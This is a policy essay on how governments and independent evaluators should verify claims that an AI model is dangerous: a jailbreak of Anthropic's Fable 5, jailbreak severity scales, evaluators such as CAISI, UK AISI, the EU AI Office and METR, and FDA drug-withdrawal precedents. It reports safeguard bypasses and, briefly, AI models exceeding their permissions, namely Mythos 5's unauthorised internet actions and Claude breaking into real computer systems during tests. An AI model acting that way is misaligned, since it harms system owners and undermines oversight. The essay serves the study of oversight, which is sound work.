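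Such trials take weeks, and a government that fears an attack may not wait for one. A developer can prepare by measuring the most that its model could do for an attacker. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to release for anyone to download and alter. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The trained model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that customers could already use. A jailbreak cannot unlock an ability that a model doesn't have, so a result like this shows the most that any future jailbreak could unlock.

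Finally, somebody has to judge whether the output would help a real attack, and the written rules do not always settle that. In July Anthropic published a list of the hacking-related requests that Fable 5's filters should block. Under that list, finding flaws that other models can already find is low-risk, but exploit development is high-risk, so Fable 5 should refuse it. Anthropic called the exploit code in Amazon's report routine defensive work, but an official using that list could reasonably classify the code as high-risk.

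The answer depends on how much work it would take to turn that code into a working attack, which only people who have done such work can estimate well. Their judgments would be more convincing if they compared the outputs of Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 without knowing which model produced each. An expert who has publicly defended or criticised Anthropic could then take part without raising much suspicion.

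### Scoring a jailbreak

In early July Anthropic released a first draft of the jailbreak scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity.)

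The scorer adds up capability gain and three other criteria, but stops at once if the capability gain is zero. Breadth is how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Amazon's finding can serve as the narrow example, if Anthropic's comparison is correct. The universal example is invented.

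| Criterion | Narrow: Amazon's finding | Universal: a jailbreak posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, since weaker models did the same | Highest: greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | Not scored | Highest: works for almost every kind of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Highest: works first time for anyone |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Highest: already public |
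| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The narrow jailbreak's score depends entirely on the disputed comparison. An official who did not accept the comparison would have to score the other three criteria. Ease of weaponisation would probably be low, since Moussouris described several manual steps. Discoverability could be zero, because that is the draft's score for a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A zero would be strange, since Amazon's researchers found the technique within two days of the launch and another team could presumably find it just as quickly.

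A universal jailbreak of a weak model also scores CJS-0 if better tools are freely available. The score can change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then, when no other tool could, would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. An order based on a score could therefore lose its justification when a rival releases a new model, so the report has to date the score and list the tools the model was compared with.

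CNAS had proposed a different set of criteria in late June. Its scale also covers how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the output is and how far the technique has spread. It adds "depth", which is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. This is useful because a model that works alone for hours can do more damage than one that answers a question.

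Resilient Cyber points out that Anthropic's draft also ignores how a model is used. The same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS, the score for ordinary software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its own, has the same weakness. The US cyber security agency has stopped using CVSS to decide which flaws federal agencies must repair first.

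### Who writes the scale

The companies drafting the scale build or host the models it will be used to rate, and one of them made the report that prompted the June order. They may disagree about a particular finding, since a high score for one company's model could help another's. But they all gain if scores are generally low, so competition does not correct for this bias. AI Frontiers also argues that developers have reason to play down jailbreaks outsiders report to them.

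The rule on zero capability gain especially favors developers, because the more of them sell a dangerous ability, the less serious a jailbreak of any one model becomes. It also makes Anthropic's own argument from June the first step of the scoring. That doesn't make the rule wrong, and another part of the draft works against developers. After adding up the criteria, the scorer can raise the level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but can never lower it. A company could still dispute the individual scores, but it could not argue the level down from CJS-3 to CJS-2 once they were added up.

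Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors rating their own flaws and would prefer that an independent body own the scale. It favors OWASP, a non-profit group that is developing a broader score for AI security flaws. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project. The project also includes representatives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as the NSA, NIST, a bank and a university, so moving the scale there would keep the developers involved while giving others a say.

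The developers have kept control so far. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are so close to the July draft that the forum appears to have taken over the idea. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reports that the three companies are also planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027.

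*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House has its own framework for evaluating the capabilities of leading models and has decided not to publish it. Secrecy may stop developers from training their models to pass the government's tests, but it also means that a developer with a CJS-0 finding cannot know whether officials would regard the finding as harmless.

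### Added danger or any dangerous ability

Anthropic and its critics also disagree about what would justify an order in principle. Hoefer (2026) sets out two possible tests in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under an added-danger test, a government acts only if the model lets an adversary do substantially more than other available tools allow. Under a capability test, it acts whenever a model has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too.

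The case for the added-danger test is that restricting one source of a widely available ability achieves very little. An attacker who loses Fable 5 can switch to Kimi K2.7, which no American order can take off the market, while the hospitals and banks that used Fable 5 to find flaws in their own systems lose a good tool. The test also keeps orders rare and requires officials to compare models before they single one out.

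The case for the capability test is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. Proof that a model adds something new may arrive only after someone has used it in an attack, and a government that waits for that proof may therefore fail to prevent the attack. The test is also easier for officials to apply, because they need to know only what one model can do, whereas the added-danger test requires current knowledge of every model in the world. Developers accept some of this reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that its members' safety rules set capability thresholds in advance, although crossing one leads to closer scrutiny and stronger safeguards rather than withdrawal.

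Another weakness of the added-danger test is that its baseline rises with each release. Suppose a government clears every model that adds no more than 10% to what attackers can already do. After ten such releases, attackers could do about 2.6 times as much, even though every release passed the test. A fixed baseline would avoid this, but after a few years every model on sale would fail. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question.

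The capability test has the opposite problem: nearly every leading model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so in practice the government chooses whom to act against. To apply the test fairly, it would have to act against every model with the same ability, but in June it acted against one developer.

But the administration did not rely only on the capability test. The official who told Axios that other models did not pass the bar set by Mythos was arguing that Anthropic's model added danger. Anthropic compared Fable 5's output with what other models could produce, while the official compared the abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models. Both comparisons could be correct. Neither side has published a test of whether the bypass let users reach the abilities behind the safeguards.

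The choice of test also determines how much work the accuser has to do. To meet the capability test, Amazon needed to show only that Fable 5 had produced something sensitive, but the added-danger test also required someone to run the same task on other developers' models before the order. The only comparisons Amazon's researchers are known to have made were with other Claude models, and Anthropic published its wider comparison only after the order.

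## Who can check the evidence independently

The comparison of Fable 5 with other models would have been more convincing if a tester with no stake in the result had run it instead of Anthropic. CAISI, the NSA, the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office could each run such a test in principle, as could private evaluators. The best known private evaluator is METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems.

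Whoever repeats the test needs access to the model, preferably including a copy with the safeguards off. They also need staff who can do the work, within days if there is an emergency. They must be independent of the accuser, the developer and any officials who already want to act, and free to publish findings that embarrass any of them.

| Body | Access | Skill | Speed | Freedom from the parties | Freedom to publish |
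|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Experienced testers, but three leaders since April | Weeks or less | Belongs to the department that issued the June order | Officials paused its reports in June |
| NSA | Voluntary for unreleased models | Knows most about attackers | Hours, by officials' account | Reportedly wanted export controls before Amazon's report | Very little |
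| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary, sometimes with safeguards off | Got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours | Hours to days | Outside the US government and the companies | Publishes regularly |
| EU AI Office and its panel | Compulsory since August 2026 | Untried | Probably weeks or months | Panel members must be independent of every AI provider | Limited by confidentiality rules |
| METR | By the developer's permission | Strong, with a small staff | Weeks to months | Takes no company money, but has social ties to developers | No veto since October, but some redactions |

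### CAISI

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to testing too. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of those three later agreements from its website without giving a reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The agreements may well still be in force, but outsiders now have less information about what CAISI is allowed to test.

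CAISI can work quickly. It published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute in July 2026, the same month Moonshot AI released the model. They found that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development", as Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, noted in a letter to Lutnick.

CAISI's main weakness is that it is part of Lutnick's department. Its staff would have been judging his decision if they had reported on whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. The favourable opinion that Anthropic relayed suggests the testers did not simply tell him what he wanted to hear, but they have told the public nothing.

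In April the White House also removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The next head will know that the White House could remove them too, although good testers can keep working through changes in leadership.

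Officials also control what CAISI publishes. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the new executive order. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) dates the Journal's story to 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, so the instruction cannot have been a response to the later dispute over that model.

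*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) announced Budd's letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June. In the letter, Budd, a Republican, praised CAISI for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. The pause in publishing evidently had exceptions, since CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 came out a few weeks later. CAISI thus published its negative findings about a Chinese model itself, while its positive findings about an American model came from that model's developer.

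Officials were holding back such findings before this administration took office. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise run by NIST, which houses CAISI, and found 139 new ways past the safeguards. NIST never released the report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that, according to people familiar with the matter, the report was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said similar studies had been very hard to release under President Biden too.

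### The NSA and the executive order of 2 June

The NSA's main advantage as an evaluator is its knowledge of foreign hackers. If officials are right about its check in June, it can also work overnight. But outsiders have almost no way to assess its work.

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the NSA a central role in testing AI models before release. Section 3 tells the NSA and several departments to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Pentagon. Commerce has a say in the overall design of the process, but the order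 does not list it among those the director must consult on this decision.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model it is still building is likely to be covered. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The public launch may come much later. Section 3 also contains the clause on mandatory licensing that the White House cited over GPT-5.6.

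The order has no provision for what should happen if a model does badly, or for a new test when somebody reports a jailbreak after release, which was the situation with Fable 5. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". They also had until 1 August to set all this up, seven weeks after they acted against Anthropic. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote in September that the benchmark for covered models appeared to have missed that date.

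By early July, technology companies and policy groups were complaining that they could not see how the government assessed models. Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, adds that the civilian and intelligence agencies did not seem to be coordinating. The June order fits that description: officials cited the NSA's opinion at the time, and Kessler cited CAISI's a month later.

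The order's other relevant provision, Section 2(d), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, working with the NSA, CISA and any willing companies. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they were real and help distribute fixes.

Confirming a flaw is a form of replication, but the text covers flaws in software such as a bank's payment system. It does not mention ways of persuading a model to ignore its safeguards, so Amazon's report would have had no obvious place there. The clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, also has a narrower role now. Faegre Drinker reports that on 14 August CISA described it as a layer that sorts incoming reports and removes duplicates before they reach an existing platform.

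### The UK AI Security Institute

Among government testers, the UK institute has the strongest public record. Developers also trust it with versions of their models that they don't sell. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the institute testing Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. The institute could use that version and Fable 5 to run the missing test of whether Amazon's bypass reached the protected abilities.

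The institute also publishes results that developers may not like. On 2 December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) drew on its tests of unreleased models to warn that overseers are losing some of their ways to catch misbehaving AI systems. In August the institute reported an accident in its own tests, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately connected it. Reporting its own accidents makes an evaluator more credible when it reports other people's, but the episode also shows why a developer might hesitate to hand over a model without safeguards.

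The institute answers to the British government, which has reasons to stay on good terms with Washington and the American developers. The institute's access also depends on their goodwill.

An emergency order can also prevent independent testers from checking the evidence unless officials exempt them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the June order as a blanket restriction that included close allies, so on its face it covered the institute's staff. They would have needed an American licence to check the finding behind the order. After Anthropic switched the models off, American researchers could not test them through an ordinary account either.

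### The European Union's procedure

Of the procedures discussed here, only the European Union's can force a developer to open its model to inspection. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission this power over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission has been able to use it since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 68, the Commission chooses a scientific panel of experts to support its AI Office. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so an OpenAI employee could not assess Anthropic. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of interests.

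The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which makes sense for a step that only opens an inquiry. A company in Amazon's position could not issue an alert itself and would have to persuade the panel, whose members have no stake in the outcome. The Commission can also open an inquiry without an alert.

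The Commission can next demand documents from the developer. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents do not show whether the developer has complied with the Act, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk (broadly, large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Office must first consult a board of member states. It can request access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and the request must state the reasons and a deadline. The Commission may also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation if they meet the panel's independence rules.

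Article 93 then allows the Commission to ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Oddly, the article sets a clearer standard of proof for reducing a risk than for the more drastic step of removing a model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a withdrawal or recall if that is "necessary and appropriate".

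No alert, evaluation or request for measures under these articles has become public since August. Article 90 does not require the panel to publish its alerts, so there could be one that outsiders don't know about. Nobody yet knows how fast the procedure would run, but it was plainly not designed to finish within hours. It could also conflict with American export law. If the US government issued another order like the one in June, Article 92 could require a developer to give European experts access while the order forbade it.

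### Private evaluators

Private evaluators have no such powers, so they depend on others for funding and access. METR relies on donations and refuses money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones. The UK institute is one of its funders, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. If METR and the UK institute agree about a model, an official should therefore ask whether they used the same methods before treating their findings as two separate opinions.

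METR accepts large amounts of free model use from developers and needs their cooperation for most of its work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and METR partnered with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test without permission. The partnerships give METR early access to models. It reported on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before the model's general release.

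Anthropic has begun to use several evaluators, and *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This standard is looser than the European rule because it would not exclude a shareholder in a rival. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to corporate clients. Accenture may do careful work, but a firm that earns money from a model's success is an interested party, just as a cloud host is.

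Several proposals would replace these private arrangements with common rules. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four "assurance levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest is an audit of limited length, and the highest is continuous checking designed to catch a company trying to deceive its auditor. On 10 June, two days before the government acted against Anthropic's models, Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". In the autumn Anthropic signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

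The assurance levels would help an official by showing how thoroughly an auditor had investigated. Accreditation could keep out incompetent evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of those that qualified. Reforms like those in Gujarat would probably do more than accreditation to keep evaluators honest.

### What METR could and could not establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an evaluator's terms affect what it can find and say. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic showed METR drafts of the risk report both with and without redactions. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a later report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research, and it expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. An evaluator can evidently get a developer to fix its argument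 without having the power to order changes.

The review of 20 October dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in eight claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The report covers Mythos 5, but it addresses what the model might do by itself, while Amazon raised the question of what a user can get it to do.

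Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

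The reviewers also found that Anthropic had left certain examples out of the public version of its report, which no outside reader could have discovered. These examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Comparing what a company knows with what it publishes may be the most useful thing an outside reviewer can do.

The reviewers worked from the internal report alone, so they could not know whether Anthropic's staff had overlooked a bad result or left one out. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, although it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. By the time the review appeared, METR had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

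By then, Anthropic had put better terms in place for later work. On 15 October it announced that it was giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says it can still require some redactions.

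The first results came on 5 November. METR had much more evidence to examine than before, and it again agreed that the risk was low, this time for automated research. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the July models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The public saw little of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

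Anthropic cut nothing from the reviewers' October review, when they had seen one document, but cut most of what mattered from the November review, when they had seen far more. Reviewers with more access may see more that a company wants to hide. METR's terms offer a partial remedy, since METR can disclose that redactions exist and how far its findings depend on them. Officials could have disclosed the same things about the NSA's check in June without revealing any secrets.

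Preparing for outside review also uncovered an incident that Anthropic had missed. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

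Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic for any of this to count as a check. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and that METR itself discloses strong social ties between some of its employees and people at AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of these people. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

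METR's published criticisms make it hard to call the group a mouthpiece. But both autumn reviews supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, so neither shows what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep online. Gyges is right that Anthropic could then end the arrangement. When Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside the companies, he compared them to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

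### Whether outsiders have the skill

Developers can object, with some justification, that nobody outside the leading companies understands these systems well enough to judge them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that even the experts lack settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She therefore thinks that talk of "auditing" developers may be premature.

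That is a good reason to be modest about misalignment, but it applies much less to a jailbreak. Anyone with Amazon's prompts and access to the models can repeat the test and count the successes. The UK institute's bypass of Fable 5 suggests that outsiders can also find such flaws themselves. NIST's volunteers found their 139 bypasses in two days, though their targets were probably much easier than Fable 5. Those targets included Meta's Llama model and a program that makes video avatars.

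Outsiders need the developer's help with the parts of a system they cannot see, such as finding which filter failed or checking the usage logs for anyone else using the same trick. The developer's engineers can switch off a filter or explain a log while someone else chooses the tests and writes the conclusion. Article 92 of the AI Act allows a version of this by letting the Commission hire experts who meet fixed independence rules. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' article that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

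The rules would have to specify who must recuse themselves and when. Burns had the kind of experience CAISI needs, but his years at Anthropic were a fair reason to keep him out of any decision about Anthropic's models. The White House resolved the conflict of interest by removing him, but it also lost his expertise. A recusal rule would have kept him out of those decisions and let him test other companies' models.

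The rules would also have to cover security, because every extra tester is another place where a model or its secrets can leak. METR (2026) reported two incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. The four Claude break-ins also began with an outside evaluator, which had built a test environment that was supposed to be sealed off but left it connected to the internet.

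## Drug withdrawals: the maker supplies the data and the regulator tests outside claims

US law settles in advance who must produce evidence about a drug, but not about an AI model. A drug's maker must show that the drug is safe before selling it and must report harm afterwards. Outsiders can also submit evidence, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has half a century of experience deciding how to respond to it.

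### The maker's burden

Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States without an approved application (*New drugs*, 21 U.S.C. 355). The application must contain full reports of the studies on whether the drug is safe and works. Food and Drug Law Scholars' *Amicus Brief* (2023) explains that the FDA must refuse approval if the reports contain too little information to show safety, so a gap in the evidence counts against the maker.

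Congress put the burden of proof on drug makers in two steps. In 1938, after a poisonous syrup killed more than a hundred people, it required makers to submit proof of safety, but they could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA found the drug unsafe. The National Academies' *Regulatory Authorities for Drug Safety* describes how Congress moved the burden fully onto makers in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe.

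Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by asking for more evidence. She knew what a complete safety file would contain, and DePeau-Wilson's *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* recounts that she noticed this one had nothing on pregnancy, although the company was aiming the drug at pregnant women.

The FDA's position is weaker once a drug is on sale. Around 2006 the National Academies complained that the FDA often had to choose between doing nothing and pressing the maker to withdraw the drug voluntarily. Congress gave the agency more powers in 2007. If a maker resists a new warning, the FDA can now order one. The process allows up to 30 days for the maker to reply, 30 for discussion and 15 for the FDA to issue the order, according to the agency's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026). In the same brief, the FDA concedes that it often still relies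 on requests, including requests to take a product off the market.

If the maker refuses to withdraw a drug, the FDA normally has to give notice and offer a hearing before it can revoke approval. This can take years, and the drug can stay on sale throughout. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* reports that the FDA reviewed Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, for approval in 207 days but needed about two and a half years to withdraw it.

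Courts have enforced the right to a hearing. In 1972 the FDA withdrew approval of feed additives containing the hormone DES and denied their makers a hearing, although it called the matter "a regulatory, not a public health problem", according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974). An appeals court set the withdrawal aside.

### Phenformin and the "imminent hazard" power

The law makes one exception for emergencies. The Secretary of Health can suspend a drug's approval immediately after finding "an imminent hazard to the public health", and offer the maker an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary cannot delegate this decision, even to the head of the FDA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Imminent hazard to the public health* defines the hazard as one that needs immediate correction and should not continue during a hearing, even if the final injury has not happened yet.

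Joseph Califano, then Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, first used the power in 1977, against the diabetes pill phenformin. In some patients, phenformin caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. The Health Research Group, a consumer organisation that sold no drugs, had asked him to act. Judge Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order* in the lawsuit that followed gives the dates.

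| Date in 1977 | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Health Research Group petitions Califano |
| 6 May | FDA's drug bureau begins an ordinary withdrawal |
| 13 May | FDA holds a public hearing; makers, medical associations and doctors take part |
| 27 June and 18 July | FDA sends Califano its analysis and the options |
| 25 July | Califano suspends approval, with 90 days to end general sales |
| 29 August | Seven doctors and six patients sue |
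| 21 October | Court refuses to block the suspension |
| 23 October | Deadline for ending general sales |

Califano took 94 days to act on the petition. The administration acted against Fable 5 less than a day after Amazon shared its report.

He also had much more evidence. An FDA advisory committee had unanimously recommended removing phenformin from the market the previous October. Norway and Canada had stopped its sale after cases of lactic acidosis there, and several American hospital clinics had stopped using it. Using data from the makers, foreign research and hospitals, the FDA's drug bureau estimated that 0.25 to 4 of every 1,000 users developed lactic acidosis each year. With half of them dying, that meant 0.125 to 2 deaths per 1,000 users a year, or four to 60 deaths a month.

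Califano then asked how many people would die before the ordinary withdrawal was complete. The bureau expected the process to take another six to twelve months and estimated 10 to 700 deaths. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since four deaths a month for six months makes 24. The process also took longer than the bureau expected, with the formal withdrawal coming in November 1978, eighteen months after the process began.

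His test for an imminent hazard had five parts: how severe the harm would be while the ordinary process ran, how likely it was, what patients would risk if they lost the drug suddenly, whether the ordinary process would probably end in withdrawal, and whether anything milder would work. The third part required him to consider the harm his own action could do. He gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments and allowed limited distribution to the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks.

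The doctors and patients in *Forsham v. Califano* argued that this was not an emergency, because much of the data was old and the government had taken months to act. Corcoran disagreed that the power was limited to a sudden crisis. It was enough that serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary process could finish. Old data could support a new finding if the FDA had only recently worked out how large the risk was. He also did not think the decision was arbitrary just because respectable scientists disagreed about it.

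Two of his other answers bear on Anthropic's complaints. He accepted that the law allows a suspension before any hearing, but noted that four of the thirteen plaintiffs had testified in May and three more had sent written comments. He also held that Califano could act against phenformin first, even if other drugs were equally dangerous. By that reasoning, even if GPT-5.5 had the same weakness as Fable 5, that alone would not have made the June order unlawful.

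But Corcoran was deciding only whether to block the suspension while the case continued, and he reviewed it under a lenient standard. He provisionally assumed that the bureau's death estimates were valid. When the government asked him to end the case in its favour, he refused because material facts were still in dispute. He added in a footnote that the suspension would arguably be arbitrary if the plaintiffs could show that the estimates had no foundation. He could leave that possibility open because Califano had put his numbers in the order.

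### Later uses and refusals

Phenformin appears to be the only drug a Secretary has suspended under this power. The Health Research Group has asked for another suspension without success.

In the mid-1980s the group petitioned over two painkillers, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone. It calculated that two blood disorders killed 25.3 of every million users. The FDA accepted the English study behind this figure but recalculated the rate for the American population and got 16 per million. Secretary Margaret Heckler then compared this rate with those of other drugs, as reported in Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*.

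| Drug and cause of death | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Penicillin, allergic shock | 20 per million |
| Oral contraceptives, blood clots | 10 to 30 per million patient-years |
| Phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone, FDA's figure | 16 per million users |
| The same, petitioner's figure | 25.3 per million users |
| Phenformin, lactic acidosis, as Heckler cited it | 60 to 1,000 per million users |

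Heckler refused the petition and asked for stronger warnings instead. Her decision rested on the comparison with other drugs. It did not depend on the FDA's correction, because the petitioner's own figure also fell within the range for contraceptives. Heckler's range for phenformin is about half the one in Corcoran's opinion, but the painkillers' figures are well below both. Norway had banned both drugs, and Heckler replied that foreign regulators applied their own standards.

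A maker's promises have also helped to defeat a petition. The Health Research Group asked for a ban on the painkiller propoxyphene in 1978. According to Public Citizen, its parent organisation, the government refused partly because the maker, Eli Lilly, promised to educate doctors about the dangers. An official appraisal then found that in most visits Lilly's sales staff didn't stress the warnings. FDA (2010) asked companies to withdraw propoxyphene 32 years after the petition, citing new data on heart damage. The appraisal is a reason to check a company's promises before relying on them, though the later heart data don't prove that the first decision was wrong.

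The closest recent case is the FDA's suspension, on 22 August 2025, of the licence for Ixchiq, Valneva's vaccine against the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya. Vaccines come under a different rule, which lets an FDA official suspend a licence without going to the Secretary if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the vaccine is unsafe and a danger to health. Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) notes that such suspensions have been rare and that the rule does not directly provide for a hearing.

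The FDA had approved a stronger warning for Ixchiq only sixteen days before it suspended the licence. Prasad's *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6* explains that a new search then found four additional serious reports, bringing the total to 32 cases, with 21 hospitalisations and three deaths. Prasad gave most weight to the case of a 55-year-old man with signs of meningitis or encephalitis, because it suggested that the danger was not limited to the elderly. The FDA asked Valneva to stop distribution voluntarily, and suspended the licence a day later because the company had not indicated that it would.

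Prasad's figures are open to argument. For people under 65 who spend six months in an outbreak area, his memo gives 41 prevented hospitalisations and 485 serious adverse events per 100,000 doses. Yet he lists seven reports of such events for that age group in 32,949 doses, or about 21 per 100,000. At that rate, prevented hospitalisations would outnumber serious adverse events. Prasad says that voluntary reports usually undercount harm, but he does not explain why the gap is so large. He also points out that no trial had directly shown the vaccine to prevent disease, so its benefits might be smaller than his memo assumes.

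Readers can argue about this because the FDA published the memo. The FDA's (2025) letter to Valneva also gave the number of cases, the legal standard and the illness the vaccine appeared to cause. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited a legal ground but not the facts behind it.

### Outsiders with and without a stake

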